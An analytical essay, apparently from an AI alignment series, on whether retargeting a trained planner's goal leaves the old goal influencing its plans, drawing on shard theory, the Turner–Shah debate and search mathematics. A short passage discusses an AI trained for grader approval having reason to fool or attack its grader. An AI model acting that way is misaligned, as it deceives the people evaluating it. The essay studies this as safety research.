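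Another commenter, Evan R. Murphy, suggested a way to use the interpretability tools without rewiring anything. If developers could identify a search's target, they could restart training whenever the target was wrong, adjusting the training until the network learned the intended one. Retraining a large model is expensive, but they might not need to finish each run, because the target could settle early. Heuristics that formed later would develop around the new goal.

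## The view that the source of plans already carries motives

Shah's and Xu's arguments don't imply that a planner's leftover parts would keep tracking the old goal when circumstances change. Shard theory comes closer to implying this, because it holds that the learned influences that make up a system's values also affect which plans the system thinks of.

Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022, starting from how people come to value things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like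 the ones where it formed.

### How shards steer a planner

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first, the taste of sugar only strengthens something like a reflex to grab and drink juice that is in front of the baby. Later the baby can keep track of juice it can't see. If it happens to turn around and find the juice, the reflex takes over, and the reward now strengthens turning around as well. After many repetitions the baby has rules such as "if this movement would bring the juice into view, make that movement", which is a small piece of planning.

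The baby has other shards too. With juice on one side and a friendly adult on the other, it could keep turning back and forth and reach neither, so learning favours some way of settling on one plan. Turner and Pope describe this as bidding, where a bid is a change in how likely a thought or plan is to win out. When the juice shard is active, it raises the chances of plans in which the baby expects to drink juice, and perhaps lowers the chances of plans without any.

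Turner imagines an older person's liking for candy as a few thousand small rules, and he writes out three of them. One makes the person grab candy they see. Another makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while slightly hungry. The third gives their planner the subgoal of getting candy when they are hungrier, their sugar level is low and the plan they are considering would make candy obtainable. So someone on the way to the post office might start working out a detour past the sweet shop, using the same planning ability they would use to organise a move. Turner points out that deleting the salivation rule wouldn't stop the person valuing candy.

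A shard can also start the planning. In another of Turner's stories, a boy who values hard work talks with friends about a video game before a maths class. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in class. His hard-work shard gives the planner the subgoal of leaving the conversation, and he asks one of his friends about a homework problem as he walks away. He may be aware only of a wish to get away.

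None of the three candy rules contains a search. LawrenceC, who was not on the shard theory team but summarised the theory in nine theses in December 2022, explains that by default shards do not plan and only carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to produce plans that get juice, the juice shard will come to trigger that memory at useful moments. If the baby has never tried drawing its own attention to a nearby pouch, there is no particular reason to expect the shard to do that. Some shards may become more strategic. For example, a "be healthy" shard could steer someone away from the candy store so that the candy shard never activates and the planner never has to reject a candy plan.

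This picture is compatible with something like Wentworth's general-purpose search, since the shared planner accepts juice, candy and an escape from a conversation as goals. It is less compatible with his "outermost call", because Turner thinks that people have no function above the shards that their planning serves. Replacing one subgoal would redirect the planner only until the shards supplied the next one. One commenter sympathetic to shard theory doubted that a separate planner exists, and thought that planning consists of feeding the shards' outputs back in as inputs, much as a language model generates text from its own previous words. Thane Ruthenis expects a distinct planner that eventually takes over from the shards.

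LawrenceC notes that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard or procedure for finding one, and makes no specific claims about how the planner works, how much weight each shard gets or how the bids combine. Another critic complained that the theory doesn't explain how rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards that negotiate with each other. Turner agreed that this gap was substantial. The theory can therefore suggest the direction of a retargeted planner's bias but can't predict its size.

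According to LawrenceC, shard theory predicts that most shards respond to concepts in the world model and only a few to raw sensations. If a baby with a juice shard watches someone move the juice to another cupboard, the shard should start favouring the new cupboard. The planner on the number line couldn't adjust like that, because 10 is written into its heuristic. Shards that respond to concepts would count as motives, as long as they stay active after the change.

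However, "quick to reach" and "near on the map" nearly always went together in the grocery assistant's training. Reward could have attached a shard to either concept, and only a shard attached to the first would track time. Shard theory also doesn't guarantee that a shard formed in one context will be active in another.

### The vegan and the businessman

Turner's most direct statement about the source of plans comes from a comment exchange with Shah. The exchange was about essays in which Turner argued against building an AI that aims for high marks from a grader, meaning whatever evaluates its plans. Turner asks the reader to imagine a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. In the second case, the son has a reason to fool her.

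Shah asked what would differ inside the two minds. Turner had sketched code for an AI that values diamonds, in which one function scores plans by the diamonds they lead to. He first answered that the bad kind of AI would instead have a function that scores plans by how highly the AI's own diamond grader would rate them. Shah pointed out that the rest of the planner would then be the same, so it couldn't be trying any harder to trick anything. Turner replied that he should have mentioned that the part that generates plans would also differ, because a different history of rewards would have produced it.

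He wrote that one of his main lessons was that an agent's plan generator and grader are separate in theory but not in practice, so they can't be treated as "hot-swappable" parts. In his example, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman would grade the same plan differently, but they would also come up with different plans. If they saw an empty building, the activist might think of an animal shelter and the businessman of a shop before either had compared any options.

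Applied to an AI trained to get diamonds, the argument has four steps:

1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to diamonds.
2. The AI therefore spends more time on diamonds, and collects more data about them than about other things.
3. The data improves its predictions about diamonds, and further reward makes it better at coming up with diamond plans.
4. When it has to make a decision, its proposer gives diamond plans a high prior. Changing the evaluation target doesn't alter the proposer, so the prior stays high.

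The first step describes ordinary reinforcement learning. LawrenceC illustrates the second with the extreme case of a simple learner that expects little from anything it hasn't tried and always takes the best option it knows. In a predictable environment, once this learner gets a reward from one route, it takes that route forever and never learns about the others.

The second step looks weaker for systems that learn mostly from other people's data. A language model that has read what both vegans and businessmen write can propose the plans of either group. LawrenceC expects this kind of pretraining, along with imitation of humans, to fix many of the problems that come from too little exploration. But the argument still works if the model knows about emeralds, because later training with rewards for diamonds could affect which plans it proposes first.

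A more serious difficulty is that the businessman's ideas could reflect either what he knows or what he still cares about. Suppose he sincerely takes up animal welfare and keeps suggesting vegan restaurants because he used to run profitable restaurants. If restaurants stop making money and he still suggests them, he is probably relying on what he knows. If he instead switches to whatever has become profitable, his old goal of profit is still influencing his ideas. Turner says past caring refined both people's "predictive and planning machinery", which fits either possibility.

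Turner was not writing about retargeting, so applying his argument to it is an inference. He used the generator's history mainly as a reason for reassurance. He would be surprised if an AI rewarded for diamonds proposed attacking its own diamond grader, because it has no history of being rewarded for that. An AI rewarded for high grades might well propose studying how the grader works. If the first AI were retargeted, its narrow reward history might mean that it seldom proposes the best plans for its new goal, but also that it seldom proposes ways to fool its new evaluation target.

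### Five suggestions at a time

Turner's code makes it possible to see how an old generator would interact with a new grader. He called it preliminary and thought it left a lot out. For example, a real system made of shards would do many of these things at once. In outline, the planner works like this:

1. It starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the result and scores it by the number of diamonds.
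2. It samples five modifications of the current plan from the generator.
3. It considers them in order and accepts the first one that scores better than the current plan.
4. It repeats this until the generator offers no improvement, and then carries out the plan.

In the third step, the published code creates the modified plan but then predicts the consequences of the unmodified one, apparently by mistake. Since a plan can't score better than itself, the code as written would reject every modification and stick with doing nothing. There are also smaller mismatches. After accepting a modification, the code goes on to the rest of the five instead of asking for new ones, and it carries out the plan after every batch. The outline follows Turner's intention, which his comments in the code make fairly clear.

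Shah was surprised that the code looked to him like a standard planner, which predicts consequences and keeps whatever scores well. It also has the two slots that Turner warned against taking too literally, with one line calling the generator and another calling the grader. A programmer could replace the grader and the program would still run, but Turner's point concerns what the program would do after that change.

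Suppose the programmer changes the grader so that it counts emeralds instead of diamonds. The generator is still the one trained on diamonds, so 90% of its suggestions are diamond plans and 10% are emerald plans. A diamond plan incidentally yields 1 emerald, an emerald plan yields 3, and doing nothing yields none. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the planner predicts every result correctly.

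Shard theory has no agreed formula for bids, but a simple one shows where the 90% could come from. Let $P_0(p)$ be the chance that the generator would suggest plan $p$ without the diamond shard, and let $b(p)$ be the shard's bid. Then the chance with the shard is

$$P(p) \propto P_0(p)\,e^{b(p)}.$$

If the two kinds of plan would otherwise be equally common, a bid of $b = 2.2$ for diamond plans makes them about nine times as common as emerald plans. The programmer has changed the grader, but $b$ is still 2.2.

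Every suggestion now beats doing nothing, so a planner that acts on the first improvement carries out a diamond plan 90% of the time. A planner that compares all five suggestions and takes the best ends up with a diamond plan only when all five are diamond plans, which still happens $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. Turner's loop accepts the first improvement and then asks for five more suggestions, so it ends up with a diamond plan only when all six are diamond plans, which happens 53% of the time.

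The table compares this generator with two others. All three planners have the same world model and the same emerald grader.

| Share of suggestions that are diamond plans | Diamond plan chosen, first improvement | Average emeralds | Diamond plan chosen, best of five | Average emeralds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.2 | 59% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8 | 0.001% | 3.0 |

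Considering five plans nearly removes the problem when the mix is even, but leaves the planner about 1.2 emeralds short of the best result on average when the generator is diamond-trained.

This is more than a loss of skill. If a planner had learned to find rubies, with the same numbers and the same emerald grader, the best of its five plans would also average 1.8 emeralds, but its mistakes would produce rubies.

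The example doesn't show that either planner has a motive, because the 90% is an assumption and could come from a habit. The diamond planner might just be suggesting mines, and might keep doing so even if diamonds started coming from a laboratory.

### What the new target still controls

The old goal has this much influence only because diamond plans are acceptable under the new one. If they yielded no emeralds, the planner would reject them all because they would be no better than doing nothing. It would need ten suggestions on average to get its first emerald plan, and if it stopped after one batch of five, it would do nothing 59% of the time. The old goal could then make the planner slow or idle, but it couldn't get a diamond plan carried out. The planner also wouldn't choose a diamond plan that it expected to destroy emeralds, however often the generator suggested one.

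The loss can still be large. The planner's chance of missing the emerald plans depends on how rarely the generator suggests them, not on how good they are. If an emerald plan were worth 1,000 emeralds instead of 3, the best of five plans would still be a diamond plan, worth 1 emerald, 59% of the time.

The generator also determines which plan is chosen when several score the same. Suppose there are two emerald mines, each worth 3 emeralds, and one of them also contains diamonds. If 90% of the suggestions are for the mine with diamonds and the planner keeps the first of any equally good plans, it will go there 90% of the time, however many plans it considers. The planner loses nothing under the new target, but the choice might matter a lot to the developers if they took diamonds out of the goal because digging for them pollutes a river and forgot to include the river in the new target.

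### Shah's replies

Shah wrote that he mostly agreed with Turner about generators but didn't see why the point mattered. He agreed that different reward histories would produce different planners. He objected that Turner kept pointing out details the abstract argument left out without explaining how they changed the conclusion. If one AI is safer than another because of its history, the argument has to cover that history and how developers would produce it. Otherwise, in the example of a mother raising a child, she might get an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

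Turner compared the issue to the training of neural networks. A small network can sometimes reach a lower error by imitating a larger one than by learning from the data directly, so ordinary training evidently doesn't find the best settings available. He thought that describing a planner as something that makes its evaluations come out high leaves out too much, just as describing training as a search for the settings with the lowest error does. Shah considered that sort of description a decent first approximation. In the emerald example, they could each be right about different generators. "It picks the best emerald plan" is a good summary of the best-of-five planner when the suggestions are evenly mixed, but a poor one when 90% of them are diamond plans.

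Shah also questioned Turner's idea that considering fewer plans makes an AI safer. Turner worried that a planner searching every possible plan for the highest score is bound to find plans that the grader badly overrates. He thought realistic minds mostly avoid this because they consider a narrow range of fairly ordinary plans. Shah answered, much as he had answered Wentworth, that a narrow range doesn't provide any safety in itself, because someone still has to know how the AI came up with the plans it considers. Shah and Turner therefore agree that the source of plans matters a great deal.

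His examples of faulty training suggest a further problem for retargeting. Developers might reward an AI for making a picture of diamonds because they mistake the picture for the real thing. Or they might reward it while it is thinking about making pretty, transparent rocks, and end up with an AI that produces enormous amounts of clear quartz. If someone later retargeted such an AI and checked it for a leftover interest in diamonds, they could find nothing wrong, because its generator would be biased toward pictures or quartz instead.

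LawrenceC expects training on a wide variety of tasks to eliminate odd values like these, since they would sometimes reduce the AI's reward. That could make an old goal easier to identify, but not necessarily easier to remove, because the diamond example already assumes a generator that closely tracks what training rewarded. At the end of 2022, Turner moved from arguing about shards to experiments, beginning with a network that solves mazes.

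## How much search it takes to overcome a biased source of plans

When the diamond-trained generator in the emerald example made five suggestions at a time, the planner had a 59% chance of choosing a diamond plan. With 50 suggestions, the chance is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. So a retargeted planner might stop pursuing its old goal just by searching more. How much more depends on the strength of the bias and on how the planner uses its prior. Some planners only draw candidates from the prior, while others also penalize departures from it. Tree searches like the ones in game-playing programs use the prior to decide where to look next.

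### Drawing plans from the prior

Suppose each plan that the proposer draws has a probability $p$ of serving the new goal well, whatever the other draws were. All $n$ plans miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one serves the new goal is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, ten plans give a chance of about 1% and 1,000 plans give about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 plans.

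This limits Shah's claim that it hardly matters whether a system picks the best of ten plans or of a million. If one plan in a thousand is good, ten draws will almost never include a good one, but a million almost certainly will. Shah's claim holds when good plans are much rarer than one in a million. If one in a billion is good, a million draws will include a good one only 0.1% of the time.

The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same for every task. If $p$ is instead 0.1 on one task in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.001, but 1,000 draws succeed on only 1% of tasks, and more draws would not raise that rate.

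Long plans can make $p$ tiny even if no single step looks very biased. If a plan has ten steps and the proposer gives each one a probability of 0.9, it draws the whole plan 35% of the time, and seven draws give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If the old goal lowers each probability to 0.5, the proposer draws the whole plan about once in a thousand tries, and the planner needs about 3,000 draws for the same 95% chance. At 0.1 per step, the proposer draws it once in ten billion tries.

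A planner could instead build plans step by step and keep the partial ones. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau et al., 2018) introduced a method for this called Levin tree search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest ratio of length to probability. The number of extensions it makes before reaching a solution is never more than that solution's ratio. For the ten-step plan with a probability of 0.5 per step, the limit is $10/0.5^{10}$, or 10,240 extensions. This is a modest saving over 3,000 separate draws of the full plan, which take 30,000 steps. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) also gives a lower bound, which differs from the upper one only by a factor that depends on the depth and the number of actions. So in the worst case, this method can't avoid most of the extra search that a low prior requires.

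*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies the method to language models, using a model's own probabilities for its next reasoning step as the prior. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 33% of block-stacking puzzles that need two steps, 18% of those that need six and 6.5% of those that need twelve. Compounding over more steps would produce a decline like this, but longer puzzles are also harder in other ways, and nobody had changed the model's goal.

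The planner draws only three candidates for each next step, and a step that isn't drawn never enters the tree. The guarantee therefore covers only the solutions in the tree. If each draw has a 0.5 probability of producing the right step, three draws include it 87.5% of the time, so a complete ten-step plan gets into the tree 26% of the time. Otherwise the planner has to draw a new tree, because searching the old one for longer can't help.

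One easy remedy is to raise the model's temperature, which spreads probability more evenly across its options. Pendurkar and Sharon show that a higher temperature tends to lengthen the search if the model is accurate. Their formula implies that it tends to shorten the search if the model gives the right step too little probability. With two options and odds of 9 to 1 against the right step, doubling the temperature changes the odds to 3 to 1, so the step's probability rises from 10% to 25%. A plan with ten such steps becomes nearly 10,000 times as likely, though its probability is still about one in a million.

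### The prior as a hidden reward

Developers often want a planner to stay close to behaviour they already trust, so they make it pay for departing from the prior. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the prior probability of plan $x$ and $s(x)$ its score under the new target. The planner picks the probabilities $\pi(x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,s(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing. The solution is

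$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}.$$

Now suppose that training on the old goal left a prior of the form $\pi_0(x)\propto e^{r(x)/\tau}$, where $r$ is the old reward and a smaller $\tau$ means a stronger preference for plans that earn it. (In the formula for shards, this makes the bid $r/\tau$.) Substituting this prior gives

$$\pi(x)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x)+\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

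The most probable plan is therefore the one that maximizes the new score plus $\beta/\tau$ times the old reward. This is true even if nobody writes the old reward into the new target.

To put this in dollars, suppose the grocery assistant has no 15-minute rule, only a prior that falls off with travel time, with $\tau$ equal to 5 minutes. The prior assigns a probability of 79% to the corner shop, 19% to the supermarket and 1% to the warehouse. The company then has the assistant minimize the bill plus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the prior. If $\beta$ is 5 dollars, the assistant behaves as if each minute of travel cost $\beta/\tau$, or 1 dollar. The table adds this hidden charge to the bill at several rates.

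| Hidden charge per minute | Corner shop | Supermarket | Warehouse | Most probable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60.00 | $48.00 | $39.00 | Warehouse |
| $0.50 | $62.50 | $54.00 | $51.50 | Warehouse |
| $1.00 | $65.00 | $60.00 | $64.00 | Supermarket |
| $2.00 | $70.00 | $72.00 | $89.00 | Corner shop |

The assistant favours the warehouse if the charge is below about 69 cents a minute, and the corner shop if the charge is above about $1.71.

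More computation makes the assistant better at finding the plan with the lowest total, including the hidden penalty, so it doesn't remove this bias. To weaken the old goal, the company would have to lower $\beta$ or change the prior.

#### When the form fits

The exponential form is exact for an optimal maximum-entropy policy, meaning one trained to the best possible balance between reward and randomness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Residual Policy Gradient* that when such a policy is the prior, the usual KL penalty makes a system pursue the old reward and the new one together, with equal weight if $\beta$ equals $\tau$. They add that real priors may be neither optimal nor of this form, and that developers may not know a given prior's $\tau$.

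*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the probability of a whole sequence of actions takes this form if each action has only one possible result and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The prior can then contain a surprisingly complete record of the old goal. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a method called residual Q-learning, which starts from a policy that is optimal for some reward and computes the best policy for that reward plus a new one. The method does not require the old reward as an input, because the old policy's probabilities provide enough information.

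Language models differ slightly because they start from pretraining. If developers then train one on the old reward with a KL penalty, the ideal result is the pretrained distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$. Retargeting with a second penalty would still give the old reward a weight of $\beta/\tau$, and would also favor whatever was common in the pretraining data.

The algebra alone can't establish a motive, though, because you can write any prior with no zeros as an exponential by defining $r$ as $\tau\log\pi_0$. If the assistant's prior is a fixed list of shops, this "reward" is for going to the corner shop, and it stays the same when roadworks put that shop 40 minutes away. The hidden term tracks the old goal only if the prior responds to travel times.

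#### A robot that should run sideways

One comparison in the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues comes close to retargeting. They took policies trained to move simulated robots and added a planner, which randomly varies the old policy's actions to produce candidates and weights them by their predicted score. In one version the score contains only the new reward, so the old goal can affect the plan only through the candidates.

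A four-legged robot called Ant had an old reward for running along one axis and a new one for moving at right angles to it. Under the new score, Ant still earned 82% as much of the old reward as before. It earned about 5,090 points from the old reward and 1,010 from the new one. An agent trained on both earned about 4,310 from the new one, so Ant could evidently have moved sideways much faster. When the researchers added the logarithm of the prior to the score, making the hidden reward explicit, Ant kept 97% of its old reward.

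This shows a source of plans pulling behaviour toward an old goal, but not whether the pull comes from a motive or a habit. It could be a habit, since small random changes to a forward gait may never produce a sideways one. Three other robots kept between 80% and 99% of their old reward, although their new tasks, such as jumping higher or sparing a joint, conflicted less with the old ones.

A harder task gave the opposite result. GT Sophy is a program that beats the best human players at the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*, partly by cutting across the grass, and the researchers wanted it to stay on the track. When candidates came from the old policy and the score measured only staying on the track, the car left the track completely at the first corner and never finished a lap. When the score also included the logarithm of the prior, the average lap took 123.3 seconds instead of 117.8, and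 the number of time steps spent off the track fell from 93 to 9. So drawing candidates from an old policy doesn't always preserve the old goal, and an explicit penalty for leaving the prior can preserve it much more reliably.

### How tree search uses its prior

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one action after another until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. A neural network estimates that position's value, and the search adds the estimate to the averages for the actions that led there. At every position along the way, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest

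$$Q(a)+c\,\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after taking $a$, and $\pi_0(a)$ is its prior probability. $N$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, $n(a)$ counts those that took $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that grows while the search tries other actions and shrinks when it tries $a$. For the same number of visits, an action with a prior of 0.5 gets 50 times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.01. At the end, the program chooses an action based on visit counts, without directly comparing values.

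Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, calls this rule the de facto standard among AlphaZero's successors and notes that its designers seem to have found it by experiment. Weichart's tests include trees whose priors have the exponential form, with each action's true value in place of $r$. These priors greatly reduced the search's losses compared with uniform priors. The tests didn't include misleading priors, which are the relevant kind after a goal change.

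An explanation of what the rule does came from Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They proved that the share of visits each action receives tracks the probabilities $y(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda_N\sum_a \pi_0(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{y(a)},\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This is again value minus a penalty for leaving the prior, but the penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A hundred times as many simulations make it about ten times as weak. In this kind of search, unlike the grocery assistant with a fixed $\beta$, more computation does wear the old goal away.

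The divergence also has its arguments reversed, with the prior first. It becomes infinite if $y$ gives zero probability to an action that the prior allows, so every such action keeps some probability. The solution is $y(a)=\lambda_N\pi_0(a)/(\alpha-Q(a))$, with $\alpha$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. This isn't an exponential, so the old reward no longer appears as a separate term with a fixed weight, even if the prior has the exponential form.

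#### Two actions

Suppose there are two actions, and the one that is better under the new goal has a prior of only 0.01. Its value is higher by $\Delta = 0.1$, and $c$ is 1.25. Writing $\rho$ for the better action's prior and $y$ for its share, the solution above becomes

$$\frac{\lambda_N}{\Delta}=\frac{y(1-y)}{y-\rho}.$$

When the penalty $\lambda_N$ equals the gap $\Delta$, this simplifies to $y^2=\rho$, so the better action's share is the square root of its prior. Here that share is 10%, which the search reaches after about 150 simulations. The table compares this case with an even prior.

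| Better action's share of visits | Simulations with a prior of 0.01 | Simulations with a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 152 | Exceeds this from the start |
| 50% | 600 | At this level from the start |
| 90% | 15,300 | 3,080 |
| 99% | 1.5 million | 380,000 |

After 50 simulations, the better action would have only about 2% of the visits. A program that plays its most-visited action would switch to the better one after about 600 simulations, but one that picks actions in proportion to their visits would still choose the worse action a tenth of the time after 15,000 simulations.

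Much of the search needed in the lower rows comes from the algorithm being slow to abandon any action. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, illustrate this with two slot machines and an even prior. The search never completely abandons the worse machine, whose share falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The biased prior does most of its harm early in the search, which is when a planner with little computation has to act.

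A smaller gap between the two actions takes much more search to overcome the prior. If the better action were ahead by 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would need about 15,600 simulations to reach a 10% share and 1.5 million to reach 90%. If the two actions were equally good, their shares would stay at the prior however long the search ran, as with the two emerald mines.

#### Getting the first visit

These figures assume that both values are known from the start, but the search has to try an action to learn its value. In the version that Frankston and Howard describe, an untried action starts with a value of zero. Suppose the worse action is worth 0.5 and the better one 0.6. The search won't try the better action until its bonus, $1.25\times 0.01\times\sqrt{N}$, closes the gap of roughly 0.5, which takes about 1,800 simulations. With a prior of one in a million instead of 0.01, it would take about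 160 billion simulations. Grill and colleagues also mention this problem. An action that the search never samples can't gain probability when the program learns from its own searches.

A real program has recovered from a wrong prior. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style system on Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from one heap at a time and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple formula gives the winning moves, so the system's choices can be checked exactly. In one position with six heaps, the four moves with the highest priors, led by one at 47%, all lose. The only winning move received three visits in 64 simulations, close to the 60 per move used in training, and still only three in 1,024. It had 54% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after about 4 million.

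Accurate values don't guarantee a quick recovery either, because a small early reward can keep the search in the wrong part of the tree. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) considers a binary tree with an even prior and one reward $\alpha$ close to the root, on the side away from the target. If a level-by-level search finds the target in $T$ steps, AlphaZero's rule takes at least on the order of $(\alpha T)^2$ steps. A diamond plan that yields a single emerald might delay a search in the same way when much better emerald plans are deeper in the tree.

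### Soft priors and hard pruning

A soft prior gives an option a small but positive probability, whereas pruning sets the probability to exactly zero, and then no search budget helps. With $p=0$, the chance of drawing a good plan is $1-(1-0)^n=0$ for every $n$. Multiplying a prior of zero by $e^{s/\beta}$ still gives zero, however good the plan is, and a tree search can't visit a pruned branch. The assistant's 15-minute rule is equivalent to a hidden reward with an infinite penalty for distance.

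When a search has few simulations, it can rule out actions that the prior only rates as unlikely. Frankston and Howard propose a faster tree search that allocates simulations in advance, in proportion to the prior. Any action that receives none gets a final probability of zero. With 50 simulations, one goes to the starting position and 49 go to the actions, so an action with a prior of 0.01 receives one simulation 49% of the time and none otherwise. If a plan needs two such actions in a row, the search needs about 10,000 simulations to try the plan once on average.

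Developers have good reasons to accept this. On a single position the method is often more than 40 times as fast as the usual search, and the networks it trains reach the same quality in about a third of the time. As with the 15-minute rule, the losses would appear only after the goal changed.

The language-model planner of Pendurkar and Sharon also has a hard cutoff. Each time the model writes a token, which is a word or part of a word, it chooses from the 50 most likely ones. A plan that requires a token outside those 50 at any step has zero probability, no matter how many trees the planner samples.

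An engineer could soften a hard rule by letting some draws ignore it. Suppose one draw in a hundred ignored the 15-minute rule, and one in ten of those draws was a trip to the warehouse. Then $p$ would be 0.001 again, and 3,000 draws would find the warehouse with 95% probability. This works only if the engineer knows the rule exists and the assistant can still represent the plans that the rule excludes.

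### When the values are wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the planner can recognise a good plan when it finds one. Another Nim position shows what can happen when it can't. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, the system's prior put 97.4% on a losing move. After about 4 million simulations, the only winning move had received 0.00021% of the visits. Zhou and Riis blame the overconfident prior, but the system's value estimate for the winning move was probably wrong too. Their percentages work out to one visit to that move in the first 64 simulations, still one after 65,536, and about nine at the end. If the early visit had revealed a win, the selection rule would have quickly sent the search back there.

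On a board with seven heaps, the prior was nearly even across the 49 possible moves, so the search had no strong bias to overcome. The value estimates were close to zero for every move, so they didn't help the search tell winning moves from losing ones. After 4 million simulations, the three winning moves had about 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.2% of the visits, each less than the 2% or so that an even split would have given it.

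Errors like these are likely to be worst where a biased prior has kept the system from searching. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns its own world model. MuZero had used 10 to 50 simulations in most of the environments studied, and raising the number to 625 lowered its median reward by 4.7 percentage points. Errors in the world model may be part of the reason, since *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model can become less accurate for behaviour unlike its training data.

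But when Hamrick and colleagues also gave the search a perfect simulator and replaced the usual tree search with one that tries every action in order, ignoring the prior, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, choosing the highest-valued of all five actions did much worse than following the prior without any search. The researchers suggest that the value estimates are less accurate for actions the prior rates as unlikely, because the system rarely took them in training.

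A retargeted planner could face a harder version of this problem, because it most needs to evaluate the plans its old prior neglected and has the least experience with them. It may reject a good plan after a single visit if it scores those plans too low, and a wider search will find more bad plans that look good if it scores them too high. Exact scores would avoid both errors. A company that can look up the real price of every basket needs only enough search to reach the warehouse, while a system that has to estimate the long-run effects of an unfamiliar plan may need new training data first.

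## Whether a learned world model retains the old goal

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the planner correctly predicts each plan's results. Those predictions come from the world model, which retargeting does not change. The model might still work well for the new goal, because its predictions are about facts. The drive to the warehouse takes 25 minutes whether the assistant's job is to save time or money. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats this as a main advantage of world models. They represent how the environment works separately from any task, so a model can serve a new task once someone redefines the reward.

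*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers some support. It describes a way to reconstruct a world model from an agent that pursues many different goals. In a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reconstruction became more accurate as the agent got better at goals that take many steps. An agent that can reach many different goals evidently has to know how its environment works. This is less reassuring for an agent with only one goal, which can get by knowing only what that goal requires.

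### How one goal can shape a model

A planner gathers most of its data while pursuing the old goal, so that goal affects what it learns about. For example, an assistant that always shops nearby sees many bills from the corner shop and hardly any from the warehouse.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) tested this with a simulated cheetah. Its main agent, Plan2Explore, explored without reward by seeking out situations where five predictors disagreed about what would happen next. For comparison, another agent, Dreamer, which learns a world model from images and practises inside it, collected data only while learning to run forward. The researchers then specified four tasks and had each agent learn them inside its own model, with no further experience of the environment. Dreamer's model was good enough for running forward, but on running backward, flipping forward and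 flipping backward, it did about as badly as a model learned from random movements. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four tasks.

A low score for running backward doesn't show whether the cheetah still ran forward or just fell over, so the cause could be plain incompetence. But ignorance can favour the old goal if the planner goes on learning. Suppose the assistant misjudges the warehouse bill, which would be $39. If it guesses $30, it shops there and corrects the guess. If it guesses $55, it goes to the supermarket, pays $48 and never finds out. The planner therefore corrects errors that make unfamiliar plans look good, but it can keep errors that make them look bad indefinitely. It then keeps returning to the places it knows because of the old goal.

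A model can also be narrow by design. MuZero trains its model to predict only reward, value and the action that the search will choose. The model never has to predict the next screen or board position. This design is based on value equivalence, the idea that a model is good enough if planning calculations give the same results with it as with the real environment.

To state this exactly, let $v(s)$ be an estimate of the reward still to come from state $s$, and let a policy $\pi$ be a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Bellman update improves the estimate by looking one step ahead:

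$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ gives the probability of each next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A model is value equivalent to order $k$ for a set of policies and a set of estimates $v$ if $k$ updates in a row with the model give the same result as with the real environment, for every policy and estimate in those sets. *What model does MuZero learn?* explains that a model that meets this condition for every deterministic policy as $k$ grows without limit is enough to plan optimally.

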